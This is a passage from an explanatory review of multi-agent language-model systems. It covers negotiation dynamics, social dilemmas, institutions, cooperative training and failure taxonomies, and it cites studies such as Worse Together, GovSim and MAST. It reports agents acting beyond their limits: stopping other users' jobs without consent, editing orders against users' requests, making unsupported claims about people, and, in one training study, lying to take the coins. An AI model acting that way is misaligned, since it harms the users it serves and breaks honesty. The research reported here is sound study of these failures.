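| Symbol | Meaning | In the contract |
|---|---|---|
| wₜ, uₜ | The proposal after each agent's turn in round t | A pair such as (0.1, 0.1) |
| w*, u* | The agents' targets | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Δ = u* − w* | The objective gap | (1, 1) |
| S_W, S_U | Each agent's prompt geometry, the matrix that sets how strongly it corrects errors in each direction | diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 1) |
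| η | The step size, the same for both agents | 0.1 at first |

The matrix diag(3, 1) has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the contractor's agent corrects the support hours three times as strongly as the warranty. The shop's agent corrects both equally strongly.

In a regression problem, the geometry comes from the examples in the prompt. If the rows of X_W are the inputs of W's n examples, then S_W = (1/n)X_WᵀX_W, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The agent corrects errors strongly in directions where the examples vary widely. In the one-number problem above, S was the average of 1² and 2², or 2.5. For ordinary prompts, Cosentino and colleagues propose a similar matrix built from the model's internal representation of each token. A prompt full of legal text would emphasise different directions from one full of code. This is an analogy, as they did not measure such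 a matrix in any of their experiments.

Each update is one gradient step on the agent's own loss. For W the loss is

L_W(x) = ½(x − w*)ᵀS_W(x − w*),

and L_U has the same form with S_U and u*.

Suppose the negotiation starts from the contractor's ideal, (0, 0), where W has nothing to correct, and η = 0.1. U moves both terms a tenth of the way to its own target, giving (0.1, 0.1). W then reduces the hours term by 30 per cent and the warranty term by 10 per cent, giving (0.07, 0.09), and U's next move gives (0.163, 0.181). The proposal keeps moving away from the contractor's target even though W partly reverses the change on every turn.

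The drift comes to an end if the steps are not too large. In a direction where an agent corrects with strength λ, its turn multiplies the distance to its own target by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks when ηλ is between 0 and 2. Cosentino and colleagues therefore require that both agents make some correction in every direction, and that

0 < η < min{2/λ_max(S_W), 2/λ_max(S_U)},

where λ_max is the largest strength in any direction. In the contract, η must be below 2/3. The proposals then settle into a single repeating pair, one after W's turn and one after U's, wherever they started. The condition is stricter than necessary, since one agent's small steps can make up for the other's overshooting.

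### Where the agents settle

Let w and u be that repeating pair. The two updates become

w − u = −ηS_W(u − w*) and u − w = −ηS_U(w − u*).

Adding them makes the left-hand sides cancel, and dividing by −η gives

S_W(u − w*) + S_U(w − u*) = 0.

The first equation also shows that w and u differ by an amount proportional to η. When η is small, both are close to a single point x, which satisfies S_W(x − w*) + S_U(x − u*) = 0. Solving for x gives

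x = (S_W + S_U)⁻¹(S_W w* + S_U u*).

This is an average of the two targets, weighted by how strongly each agent corrects. The expression that equals zero at x is also the gradient of L_W + L_U, so x is the proposal with the smallest total loss.

Cosentino and colleagues call the result a biased equilibrium, in which the agents degrade each other's performance. Each agent does perform worse against its own target, but x is the best available compromise if the two losses are weighted equally. A single agent with both agents' examples in its context would also reach x by gradient descent, so in this model the exchange is useful only when the two sides cannot pool their information.

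The plateau error, the distance from its own target at which an agent stops improving, follows by subtraction. Writing S for S_W + S_U,

x − w* = S⁻¹(S_W w* + S_U u* − S w*) = S⁻¹S_U Δ,

x − u* = −S⁻¹S_W Δ.

The squared errors are therefore

‖x − w*‖² = ΔᵀS_U S⁻²S_U Δ for W, and

‖x − u*‖² = ΔᵀS_W S⁻²S_W Δ for U.

The formula for each agent's error has the *other* agent's geometry in the outer positions. An agent ends up far from its target in the directions where its partner corrects more strongly.

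In the contract, S = diag(4, 2), and the agents settle at x = (1/4, 1/2).

| | Support hours | Warranty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the contractor's target | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Distance from the shop's target | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.8125 |

The contractor gets most of what it wanted on hours because its agent pushes harder for them. The agents push equally hard on the warranty, so they split it evenly. Splitting both terms evenly would give each side a squared error of 0.5, which looks fairer, but it would raise the total loss from 0.625 to 0.75.

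The formulas hold for small steps. At η = 0.005, the step size that Cosentino and colleagues used, the exact squared errors in this example are 0.310 and 0.810, measured just after each agent's own turn. At η = 0.1 they are 0.260 and 0.757. Both are a little lower because each agent has just moved the proposal toward its own objective.

Small steps, however, make convergence slow. At η = 0.005, the warranty term takes about 69 rounds to cover half its remaining distance, while conversations with an echo in the hotel, car and supply negotiations lasted about ten turns. Even at η = 0.1, a proposal that starts at the contractor's ideal reaches only (0.24, 0.34) after ten turns, short of U's eventual resting point of (0.27, 0.53). In a short negotiation, who writes the first draft may therefore matter as much as the prompts, and the plateau formulas don't account for this.

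### Equal errors and angles

Cosentino and colleagues remark that when both geometries are multiples of the identity matrix, so that each agent treats all directions alike, the two plateau errors are identical. This is true only if the multiples are equal. With S_W = aI and S_U = bI, where I is the identity matrix, the squared errors are

(b/(a + b))²‖Δ‖² for W and (a/(a + b))²‖Δ‖² for U.

If a = 3 and b = 1, U's squared error is nine times W's. Each agent gives all terms equal weight, but W pushes harder than U on every term.

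They also relate the errors to the angle between the two targets, treating each target as a vector from the origin. They prove upper and lower bounds on the errors that never fall as the angle grows, and in 1,000 simulated interactions, larger angles went with larger errors. Even when the targets were only about 6 degrees apart, neither agent reached its own target.

For a particular pair of agents, W's error can fall as the angle between the targets grows, contrary to the trend. Keep the contract's two matrices and let W's target be (1, 0). If U's target is (0, 1), at 90 degrees, W's squared error is 0.3125. If U's target is (−1, 0), at 180 degrees, W's squared error is only 0.25, because the whole gap lies in the direction that W corrects most strongly. The angle also depends on where zero is set, which is arbitrary for contract terms. The gap Δ does not depend on that choice, so it is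 the better quantity to estimate.

### An agent that overwrites the other

The compromise disappears if one agent takes large enough steps. With a single term to settle, ηS_U is just a number, the share of the distance to its target that U covers in one turn. If that share is 1, U's update becomes

uₜ₊₁ = wₜ₊₁ − (wₜ₊₁ − u*) = u*.

U replaces whatever W wrote with U's own target. W can move the proposal back on its next turn, but it reaches its own target only if it also overwrites the proposal completely. If both agents overwrite, the proposal keeps alternating between the two targets, and the outcome depends on who has the last turn. An agent that ignores a colleague's draft and writes a new one from scratch is overwriting in this sense.

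### A helper that changes its target

So far both targets have been fixed. Cosentino and colleagues also let U act as a helper, with a new temporary target on every turn, and show that U can take W directly to w*. In their experiment, W reached its target much faster in three alternating steps with a helper than it did alone.

They stress that the helper does not have to know w* in advance. It does have to know S_W and η, however, and then a single move by W reveals w*. Rearranging W's update gives

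w* = uₜ + (ηS_W)⁻¹(wₜ₊₁ − uₜ).

Suppose the proposal is (1, 1), η is 0.1, and W moves it to (0.7, 0.9). The helper divides the components of the change, (−0.3, −0.1), by 0.3 and 0.1 respectively and gets (−1, −1), so W's target must be (0, 0).

The helper then needs a temporary target v that will make its own next step land on w*. The formula in the paper simplifies to

v = wₜ₊₁ − (ηS_U)⁻¹(wₜ₊₁ − w*).

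In the example, v = (−6.3, −8.1). The helper moves only a tenth of the way to its target in a turn, so it aims ten times as far as it needs to move. A tenth of the way from (0.7, 0.9) to (−6.3, −8.1) is (0, 0). Cosentino and colleagues compare this to Newton's method, which uses the curvature of a loss to jump to the minimum instead of approaching it in small steps.

Small steps make the calculation sensitive to errors in the observed move. At η = 0.005, in a direction where W corrects with strength 1, an error of 0.001 in the move becomes an error 200 times as large, or 0.2, in the estimated target. Language-model agents also have no exact S_W for a helper to read. When one designer runs both agents, putting W's goal in the helper's prompt is simpler.

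### Design advice from the model

Cosentino and colleagues first advise giving all agents a shared objective, stated in every prompt, and leaving out instructions that give them conflicting aims. The squared errors grow with the square of the gap between the agents' objectives, so halving the gap cuts them to a quarter. The advice suits the login reviewers but not the contract, where the gap reflects a real difference between two clients. The shop would not want its agent to adopt the contractor's wishes just to make the negotiation converge.

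They also recommend balanced prompts, which do not concentrate on a single feature. For agents on opposite sides, a designer would also have to compare the prompts with each other, because two prompts can each be balanced and still give one side most of what it wants, as the case of a = 3 and b = 1 shows. For agents on the same side, some imbalance may be deliberate. A security reviewer should push harder on security than a speed reviewer does, so that the weighted average favours security where it should.

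The third recommendation is to limit how much one agent can overwrite. A harness could blend an untrusted agent's changes with a trusted version, or send critical decisions to an oversight agent whose prompt matches the shared goal. In the contract example, the harness could let each agent propose edits to a clause but not replace the whole draft. This recommendation depends least on the details of the model, because an agent that can replace everything will determine the result whether or not it uses gradient descent.

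Cosentino and colleagues also suggest letting agents adapt their intermediate goals to what a partner needs, as the helper does. They suggest that designers estimate the gap and the geometries in advance and revise any setup with large predicted errors. This estimate takes one calculation in regression problems, but for prompts in ordinary language the geometry has only a proposed definition. They present their results as hypotheses to test on real systems.

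### Agents as constraints and agents as a crowd

Many agents have a range of acceptable outcomes rather than a single ideal one. A contractor's agent might accept anything up to 10 support hours a month, and the shop's agent anything from 6 upwards. *Multi-Agent Constraint Factorization Reveals Latent Invariant Solution Structure* (Scofield, 2026) models agents of this kind. Each agent has a set of acceptable proposals, and on its turn it moves the current proposal to the nearest point in that set. If the proposal is already acceptable, the agent leaves it unchanged.

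Scofield assumes that the sets are convex, meaning that anything between two acceptable proposals is also acceptable, and that at least one proposal satisfies everyone. A standard result then implies that repeated turns lead to proposals that all the agents accept. For example, if the contract starts at 0 hours, the shop's agent moves it to 6, the contractor's agent agrees, and neither has any plateau error. If the contractor would accept at most 4 hours, no proposal satisfies both agents, and the contract goes back and forth between 4 and 6. Scofield also covers softer constraints, which agents enforce only partly on each turn, as in the two-agent model.

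Scofield also argues that a single agent applying all the constraints at once generally could not reach these solutions, even with the same information. The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion, that an agent enforcing only its own constraints may stop too early. In the idealised model, an agent that knew every constraint could move directly to the nearest proposal satisfying them all. A real model might well handle ten constraints more easily one at a time because its attention is limited, but the convergence theorem does not cover that effect.

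Larger groups call for a different kind of description. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026) model a network of agents that answer the same question, each with its own piece of evidence. At every step, one agent chosen at random reads its neighbours' latest answers and responds again. The model ignores the wording and records only whether each answer is correct, uncertain or wrong. For a very large group, the share ρ_b of agents in state b changes over time s according to

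dρ_b/ds = Σₐ ρₐκₐ_b(ρ) − ρ_b,

where κₐ_b(ρ) is the probability that an agent in state a moves to state b on its turn, given the current shares. The sum counts agents arriving in state b (or staying there), and the last term removes those who were there before. As a simple case, suppose an agent without the correct answer has a 30 per cent chance of adopting it on its turn, and an agent with the correct answer has a 10 per cent chance of losing it. The group settles with 75 per cent correct, because arrivals and departures then balance.

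In general, the probabilities depend on what the other agents currently answer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the group reaches the same resting point from any start if every move has at least some minimum probability ε and the group's influence is weak, with a sensitivity L below 3ε. If ε is 0.05, for example, moving 10 per cent of the agents from wrong to correct must shift the three probabilities for any one agent by less than 3 percentage points in total. Agents that readily follow a majority would break this limit. The theorem would then no longer guarantee one outcome, and the same group might settle on the right or wrong answer depending on its first few replies.

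At least for regression, Cosentino and colleagues calculate the outcome from the prompts before the agents exchange messages. Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities in their network model from the answers of agents that have already interacted, so a designer who rewrites a role prompt would have to run the agents again and re-estimate the probabilities.

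## Agents that serve different users

In the two-agent model, the shop and its contractor settled on a weighted compromise that minimized their total loss. Agents that serve different users can do much worse. When they share a budget or calendar, each agent can act sensibly for its own user and still leave everyone worse off. Game theorists call this a social dilemma.

### The arithmetic of a social dilemma

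Suppose four agents, each working for a different user, share a resource, and each can take one unit of it. Taking a unit gives the taker 1 but causes a loss of 2, split equally among the four agents, so each loses 0.5. The taker therefore gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 whatever the others do, while the group as a whole loses 2 − 1 = 1. If all four take a unit, each ends up with 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, instead of the 0 each would have had if no one had taken any.

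In a group of *n* agents, the taker gains 1 − 2/*n* per unit taken. A lone agent bears the whole cost, so it has no reason to take anything. The gain is 0 with two agents, 0.875 with 16, and about 0.97 with 64. The incentive to take therefore grows with the size of the group, while the group's total loss stays at 1 per unit.

If a prompt states the group's total as the goal, taking a unit counts as −1 at any group size, so an agent that pursues this goal leaves the resource alone. A weaker instruction can also stop an agent from taking units. If an agent gives the others' losses a weight *a* compared with its own, taking a unit is worth 0.5 − 1.5*a* in a group of four, which is negative once *a* exceeds one third. In very large groups, *a* has to exceed one half. But each user writes the prompt for their own agent, and a user whose agent is the only one to ignore the group still gains 0.5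 per unit in the group of four.

One agent that serves all four users doesn't face the dilemma, because every cost falls on someone it works for.

### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these two arrangements in 77 scenarios across four environments. The coordinator is a single agent that acts for all the users and has every request in its context. In the teams, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can exchange messages in some conditions but not in others. The study tested up to five models in each environment. The table gives results for two of them, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with messages allowed.

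| Environment | Measure of success | Coordinator (Opus / Sonnet) | One agent per user (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget: 4 to 16 researchers share too few tokens for all their overnight jobs | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merge queue: four developers share the machines that test code before a release | Value of the changes released, compared with the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
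| Clinic, with each patient's facts in one call | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 83% / 89% | 71% / 85% |
| Clinic, with the facts spread over several calls | Same | 85% / 60% | 70% / 45% |
| Personal assistants: 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking | One user's particular request honoured | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

The other models show the same pattern, sometimes more strongly. When the facts in the clinic were scattered, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded with 93 per cent of patients as a coordinator and 57 per cent as a team. When the facts were in one call, the gap between the two was only 4 points.

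Without messages, team performance fell sharply in the compute environment, to 7 per cent for Opus 5 and 2 per cent for Sonnet 5, and assistants rarely honoured the request. In the clinic, however, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with them for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. Opus 5 reached 81 per cent without messages and 70 per cent with them on the same runs. The clinic's agents could all read and write shared patient notes, which may have made separate messages mostly a distraction.

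Extra computation cannot explain the coordinator's lead. In one pass through 74 of the scenarios, teams of Opus 5 agents that talked to each other used about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens, more than all the other arrangements combined. The clinic comparison gives the coordinator an advantage, however, because Paliskara and colleagues screened those scenarios to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle them.

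### What went wrong in the teams

In one compute scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically and, at their planned settings, use about 320,000 tokens a minute. If no agent stops any of them, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, before any job finishes, so some agent has to cancel jobs early. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so size may not account for the whole drop.

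GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Among the personal assistants, 65 to 77 per cent of team runs included an edit that went against the user's request, such as removing a dish someone had asked for.

The assistants also made claims about people that their information did not support. A Claude model judged that this happened in 58 per cent of Opus 5's team runs and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5's, but Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against those of humans. They found no proof that either the fabricated claims or the edits caused the worse outcomes.

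In the clinic, agents often failed to act on facts they already had. Dennis Ashfold, an invented patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, rings to move next week's blood test. About an hour later, his daughter rings a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put her father on the antibiotic metronidazole. According to his chart, he needs a test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin. When Opus 5's teams missed patients whose facts were scattered like this, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases, and the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted in 57 per cent. Opus 5's agents often booked such patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Missing information was a bigger problem for Sonnet 5, whose agents had brought all the facts together for only 47 per cent of the patients they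 missed.

The personal assistants had a simpler problem with information, which was that messages could arrive too late. Among runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the user's request in 94 to 99 per cent, but had the request in its context in only 47 to 67 per cent. The harness delivered messages between turns, so an agent could place an order or booking before the request was delivered.

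A conflict of interest explains only part of this. It fits best where agents cancelled other users' jobs, since those jobs compete for the same tokens. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so some of the interference was probably useful prioritising that no one had agreed to. Fabricated claims could also serve the user of the agent that made them, but the study did not measure who benefited.

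Conflict between users doesn't explain the agents' inaction well. In the 92-job scenario, one researcher wrote that Friday would be fine for her work, and another told his agent to drop as many jobs as it needed to. Their jobs account for 162 of the 288 million tokens, so only the last 26 million were in dispute. An agent that does nothing also fails its own user. The inaction looks more like diffusion of responsibility, in which agents leave undone what each would have done alone, and which also happens in teams with a single goal. Conflict doesn't explain an unread message or an ignored fact either. One of the diners, Darius, has coeliac disease and asked for two cheap side dishes so that his colleagues could eat properly. Honouring that request suited everyone and kept the order within budget.

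### Fixes that work in one place

If conflicting goals were the main problem, a common goal should solve it. The merge queue comes closest to testing this. The goal in every agent's notes was already to release the most valuable set of changes. Paliskara and colleagues added a charter in which they told the four agents that they were covering one release together and should agree on an order early, ranking the changes by value per minute of testing. In the hardest scenario, this raised Opus 5's team from 65 to 81 per cent of the best plan, but Sonnet 5's only from 55 to 58. In the two easier scenarios, the effect ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 3.

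The agents lacked an agreed view of which changes mattered most. When their notes included the release manager's priority order, Opus 5's team reached 97 per cent in the hardest scenario and Sonnet 5's reached 67. Adding an instruction that the last change in the order must be left out raised Sonnet 5's team to 95 per cent but lowered Opus 5's to 83. These variants had only four or five runs per scenario, so the differences between them are approximate. The most consistent version combined the order with a team lead, an extra agent that announced at the start which change would be left out. This version averaged 97 per cent for both models, compared with 92 and 93 for coordinators without the order.

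A team lead helped most with the compute budget. Teams with any version of the lead beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator when the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value, but that comparison is uneven because the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, a lead without further guidance lowered Opus 5's result from 65 to 38 per cent and Sonnet 5's from 55 to 44. Among the personal assistants, letting only a lead check out did no better than rerunning the failed cases.

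In the clinic, the best set of procedural instructions raised success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5. It told agents not to close an urgent call without a same-day booking, to act on facts that came from another caller, and to book before doing anything else. The coordinators, which did not have these instructions, reached only 84.3 and 74.2 per cent. Similar house rules helped the assistants much less, raising success from 44 to 58 per cent for Opus 5's teams and from 37 to 61 per cent for Sonnet 5's. One rule for food orders barred agents from changing another person's items without first getting a message of approval. Even with house rules, more than 90 per cent of the harmful edits to other users' items came before any message from the affected user's agent.

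Changes to the software helped the assistants honour the request more often. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with checkout blocked until the agent had read all its waiting messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 62 per cent, compared with 46 and 30 per cent in reruns without the block. Letting agents attach notes to an order and requiring each person's agent to confirm its own line raised the rates to 79 and 72 per cent.

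Each fix supplies the step that was missing in its environment. Forced reading would probably do little in a clinic where silent teams already do well, and a lead with sole control over checkout can still check out too early. Some fixes also need an authority that separate users may not have, such as a release manager who can rank the work of four colleagues. Four strangers booking the same clinic have no one in that role.

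### A shared lake

Researchers had already used a simulation called GovSim to study prompts that draw attention to the group's interest. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents fish from a lake that held up to 100 tons. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. The agents could safely take 50 tons a month in total, or 10 each. If the stock fell below 5 tons, fishing ended for good. Two other scenarios used the same rules for sheep on a pasture and for factories on a river.

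Most of the 15 models exhausted the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. Among the four strongest models, agents that could not talk overused the resource about a fifth more than those that could. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted all year fell to 33 per cent.

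Piatti and colleagues then borrowed an idea from moral philosophy, asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The resource lasted four months longer on average. The sentence may have helped more by giving agents the sustainable amount than by prompting them to reason ethically. When the models had to choose a catch without a group, they picked a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time.

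Unlike in the one-off dilemma, selfish agents sharing the lake also have a reason to limit their fishing, because overfishing reduces their own later catches. Many of these older models apparently failed to anticipate this.

### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. To make groups that large practical, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write strategies in plain language and then turn them into programs, which played 20 rounds against one another. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The programs could not communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated in earlier rounds.

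One of the three games has the same payoffs as the dilemma above. Holding back lowers a player's own payoff by 1 − 2/*n* and raises the group's total by 1. The prompt made a large difference in this game. Across every possible history of play, GPT's strategies cooperated 67 per cent of the time with the group prompt and 9 per cent with the selfish one. Claude's rates were similar, and Gemini's differed less, at 39 and 14 per cent. But many of the group-minded strategies cooperated only if enough others did. With Claude and GPT, the group's total payoff collapsed once the share of group-minded strategies fell to about 40 per cent.

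Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could see how well others were doing and copy their choice of model and prompt. They scored the outcome from 0, the lowest possible total payoff, to 100 per cent, the highest. When the users' agents met in groups of four, the score settled at 65 per cent in this game. In groups of 64 it settled at 4 per cent, and nine out of ten users had chosen selfish prompts. In the other two games, groups of 64 scored 23 per cent when the task was preventing a disaster and 15 per cent when it was sharing a renewable resource. The exact results depended on how strongly users favoured the more successful setups, but larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes.

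The formula explains part of the difference, since the gain from taking nearly doubles as group size rises from four to 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and users then copy these successful groups.

With only two players, an agent can retaliate against a partner that takes advantage of it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points a round against its cooperative ones, while the cooperative ones earned 3.00 with each other. Aggression gained little because most of the cooperative strategies started by cooperating and then roughly copied the partner's last move. Such retaliation doesn't work in an anonymous group of 64,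 where a player cannot punish one defector without also hurting everyone else.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Institutions can change the payoffs without relying on anyone's goodwill. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas with two or three players. Without an institution, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first, but the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of institution. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after the more successful models have become more common in the population.

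| Institution | How it works | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each agent chooses once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | Partners change every round, and agents see a new partner's record | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again and remember recent rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | Agents may let a third party choose for them, under a published rule | 0.70 | 1.00 |
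| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The dilemma with four agents shows how the two most successful institutions, contracts and mediators, work. Suppose the agents sign a contract under which anyone who takes a unit pays the others 0.6 in total. Taking a unit is then worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so even a selfish agent holds back. A mediator could instead announce that it will take nothing if all four agents delegate to it, and otherwise will take one unit on behalf of each agent that did. An agent that delegates along with the others gets 0. If it alone refuses, the mediator takes three units for the others, and the agent can do no better than −1, which it gets by taking a unit too.

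In theory, all four institutions can sustain full cooperation among rational players if repeated games are likely enough to continue and records of past behaviour go back far enough. Universal defection is also stable, so the theory does not predict which outcome a group will reach. Real models handled some institutions much better than others. They did worst with reputation, and more detailed records made it slightly less effective. With reputation, models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

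Copying successful strategies spread selfish prompts among Willis and colleagues' anonymous programs, but it spread cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' study, where agents had repetition, mediation or contracts. Tewolde and colleagues did not test groups of 64, however, and their agents had to propose the contracts and vote on them, which would be harder in a large group. Contracts also need someone to enforce the payments, which could be easier on a booking platform or a company's computing cluster than among agents that meet on the open internet.

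### Training agents with and against each other

Developers can also change the agents themselves, usually through reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it led to a higher reward than average. When several agents train separately, each treats the others' current behaviour as fixed. In the four-agent dilemma, taking a unit is then always worth 0.5 more than holding back, so training pushes every agent towards taking. Each update is correct given what the other agents are doing, but together the updates lead to a reward of −1 for every agent.

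Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, observed this drift in models from several families across three two-player games. In one game, the players split coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins ten times as much. Each player sends one message before proposing a split. The best joint strategy is to be honest and give the coins to whoever values them more. After training on their own rewards, the agents told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

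Training both agents on the sum of their rewards has the same effect as a prompt about the group's total. Pairs trained this way earned 49.9 points each per round, close to the maximum, while greedy pairs earned 27.5. But when a cooperator was paired with a greedy agent, the cooperator earned 17.5 points and the greedy agent earned 50.6.

Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that takes into account how the other agent learns. An action's advantage is how much better things went after it than they would have on average. Ordinary training weights an action at step *t* by the agent's own advantage, *A*¹ₜ. The new method uses

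*A*¹ₜ + βγ*A*²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*¹ₖ,

where *A*² is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ gives older steps less weight. The sum measures how well the agent itself has been doing recently. Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, and set β and γ to 1. If the agent's recent advantages add up to +1, the weight is −1 + 2 = 1, and training encourages the helpful action. If they add up to −1, the weight is −1 − 2 = −3, and training discourages it. The agent learns to help partners who have treated it well and to stop helping those who have not.

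In the coin game, agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6 points each when paired together. Against greedy agents, they earned slightly less than their opponents, 26.2 points to 30.0. A small model learned to cooperate when trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. When trained against a fixed copy of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model running at low reasoning effort, it learned to lie about which hand had won and took most of the coins. Prompting did not fully replace training, because telling an untrained model to return like for like worked in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the other two games.

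The method is still fragile. Two of its eight training runs ended in greedy play, and the successful runs all used models from the Qwen 2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another open model, all three runs failed and the model produced malformed text. Training also requires access to both agents' rewards, which competing companies may be unwilling to share, although the trained agent doesn't need that access.

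## Dividing a task and assigning responsibility

Agents that all work for one user have no conflicting interests, but someone still has to divide the work among them. A requirement that applies to the whole task, such as a safety limit, may then not be included in any subtask. Besides assigning subtasks, the designer therefore has to decide what each agent learns about the rest of the work, how agents return their results, and which agent checks that the results work together.

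### Delegating a research question

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system for questions that need a lot of searching, such as who sits on the boards of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent plans the research and saves its plan outside its context, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, each with its own context and its own part of the question. They search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines these and either starts more subagents or finishes. When it finishes, a separate agent matches the report's claims to their sources.

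In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. An invented prompt with all four might read: "Find out which carmakers cut production in 2021 for lack of chips, and by how much. Return one row per carmaker, with a source for each figure. Use company filings and the trade press. Another agent is covering 2025, so ignore anything after 2022."

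The lead agent also has to decide how much work a question needs. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so Anthropic added rules for this to the prompt. Finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison takes two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can use more than ten subagents.

Information can get lost when the lead agent restates what subagents found. Anthropic suggests that subagents save long outputs, such as code or reports, as files and send the lead agent only a reference. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent waited for a whole group of subagents to finish before it continued, so it could not correct a misunderstood instruction halfway through.

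To check the finished reports, Anthropic started with about 20 realistic questions and had a language model grade the answers for accuracy, citations, completeness, choice of sources and use of tools. Human testers noticed, as the automatic tests had not, that the agents preferred web pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Adding advice about source quality to the prompts helped.

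On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with subagents running on Claude Sonnet 4, scored 90.2 per cent higher than one Opus 4 agent working alone, but the comparison did not hold token use equal. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage probably came from reading more, which Anthropic gives as the main reason such systems work. In 2025 Anthropic considered most coding tasks a poor fit for multi-agent systems because the parts depend too much on one another, though its coding tools have since gained subagents and agent teams.

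### A classification of failures

Anthropic found these problems by watching its own agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looked for common failures across seven frameworks. Expert annotators studied 150 traces, which are complete records of a team's run, and listed 14 kinds of failure in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). A language model then applied the list to 1,642 traces.

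| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disregards its task or role, repeats steps, or does not know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores a colleague's input or withholds information |
| Verification | 23.5% | The team stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all |

In a smaller set of 210 traces, the shares were 41.8, 36.9 and 21.3 per cent. To measure how far annotators agreed, Cemri and colleagues used Cohen's kappa,

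κ = (*p* − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate that chance would produce. The human experts reached 0.88. The language model agreed with them 94 per cent of the time, which sounds better but gives a kappa of only 0.77. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74 per cent agreement, presumably because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces.

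Other annotators have agreed less on such labels. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software backgrounds sorted failures into four categories derived from MAST, and their kappa for the main category was 0.62. Small differences between the shares in the table therefore mean little.

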